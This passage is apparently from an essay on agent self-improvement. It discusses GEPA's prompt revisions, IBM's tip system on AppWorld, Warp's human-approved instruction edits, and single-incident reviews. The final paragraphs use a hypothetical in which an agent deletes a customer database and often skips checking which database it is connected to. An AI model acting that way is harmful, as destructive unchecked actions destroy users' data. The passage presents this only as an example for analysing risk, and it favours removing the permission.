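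GEPA can also make prompts much worse when it has little data. With 30 training examples in *MAGE* (2026), its revised prompts scored 34.0 percent on new tasks, compared with 62.4 percent for the original prompt. The paper attributes this drop to learning from failures with a small training set. The quality of the starting prompt probably matters too, since GEPA more than doubled the accuracy of very poor prompts with only 70 examples in experiments by Liu and colleagues. These results are a reason for the payroll agent not to revise freely just because it lacks data.

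The IBM system by Fang and colleagues comes closer to learning from single failures. It analyzes individual runs and writes tips about effective strategies, recovery from errors, and wasted steps. It merges overlapping tips and gives the agent those that seem relevant to its next task, without first testing whether they help. On 168 new AppWorld tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 69.6 percent without tips and 73.2 percent with them, a difference of six tasks. The same group later treated differences of fewer than five tasks as noise, so this gain is barely above that level.

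The tips improved a stricter measure more. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, usually with three variants each. With tips, the agent completed every variant in 36 of 56 scenarios (64.3 percent), compared with 28 (50.0 percent) without them. However, with one method of retrieving the tips, the agent scored slightly lower on both measures than it did without tips. The researchers give one score per configuration, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

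These results are still some evidence that lessons from single runs can help without testing each one separately. AppWorld may suit this approach because many of its failures have causes visible in a trace, such as a missing payment method or a login with the wrong password. The system also limits the damage from a bad tip by showing it only for similar tasks, and it learns from successes as well as failures.

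Warp, which makes a terminal and coding tools for software developers, uses human feedback instead of benchmark scores to improve an agent. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) is a company account of the method, published on the website of Anthropic, whose models Warp uses. The agent sorts new problem reports, and people comment on its work. A second agent periodically collects the comments and proposes a small edit to the first agent's instructions. A person must approve the edit.

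In Segner's example, the sorting agent left out the label "ready to spec". A maintainer explained why the label belonged there, and the second agent proposed a rule based on that explanation. One comment was enough because the maintainer was explaining what the label means, so there was no failure rate to estimate. A customer's complaint about a late invoice, by contrast, gives the agent a result without a reason. The account has no performance figures from before and after the edits, so it can't show how much Warp's agents improved. It advises developers to assume that some feedback will be wrong and to keep a person in the loop.

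The gains reported for the Darwin Gödel Machine and GEPA are weaker evidence for immediate revision than they appear. Both systems generate proposals from very few failures, then spend most of their effort testing them on tasks where a bad version harms nobody. The invoice agent could copy them by drafting an edit after every timeout, as long as it treated each draft as a candidate to test and kept sending invoices with its current procedures.

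### What people do after a single incident

Hospitals and software companies commonly review a serious incident after it happens once. Reviewers can reconstruct the event in detail and identify missing safeguards. But they can't tell from one event how often it would happen again, so they need other evidence to decide whether a costly change is worthwhile.

Events that alarm people don't always have a special cause. Mohammed gives a patient's upper blood pressure readings over 26 days before treatment. The median was 174, the highest was 194 and the lowest was 142. Calculating control limits from the average day-to-day change gives a range of about 144 to 202. The patient's blood pressure was too high throughout and needed treatment, but the 194 was within the limits and was no more of a reason to treat it than the other readings. The reading to investigate was the 142, because it was just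 outside the limits. A special cause can be favorable, and Mohammed recommends learning from favorable causes and making them part of the process.

For common causes, the advice is to change the part of the process that most limits the result. In the handwriting example, most of the variation comes from the hand, so typing the letters on a computer would make a large difference, while a better pen or smoother paper would make little. After an agent deletes a database, telling it to double-check the database name would probably help little, since it can misread the name during the check as well. Taking away its permission to delete customer data would help more.

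Reviewers can also look for the same unsafe step in runs that ended well. Suppose the agent issued 400 deletion commands before the disaster, and reviewers find in the logs that it ran 30 of them without checking which database it was connected to. Although only one database was lost, those 30 skipped checks are enough to estimate how often the agent takes this risk, and to measure within a few weeks whether a new procedure makes it do so less often.
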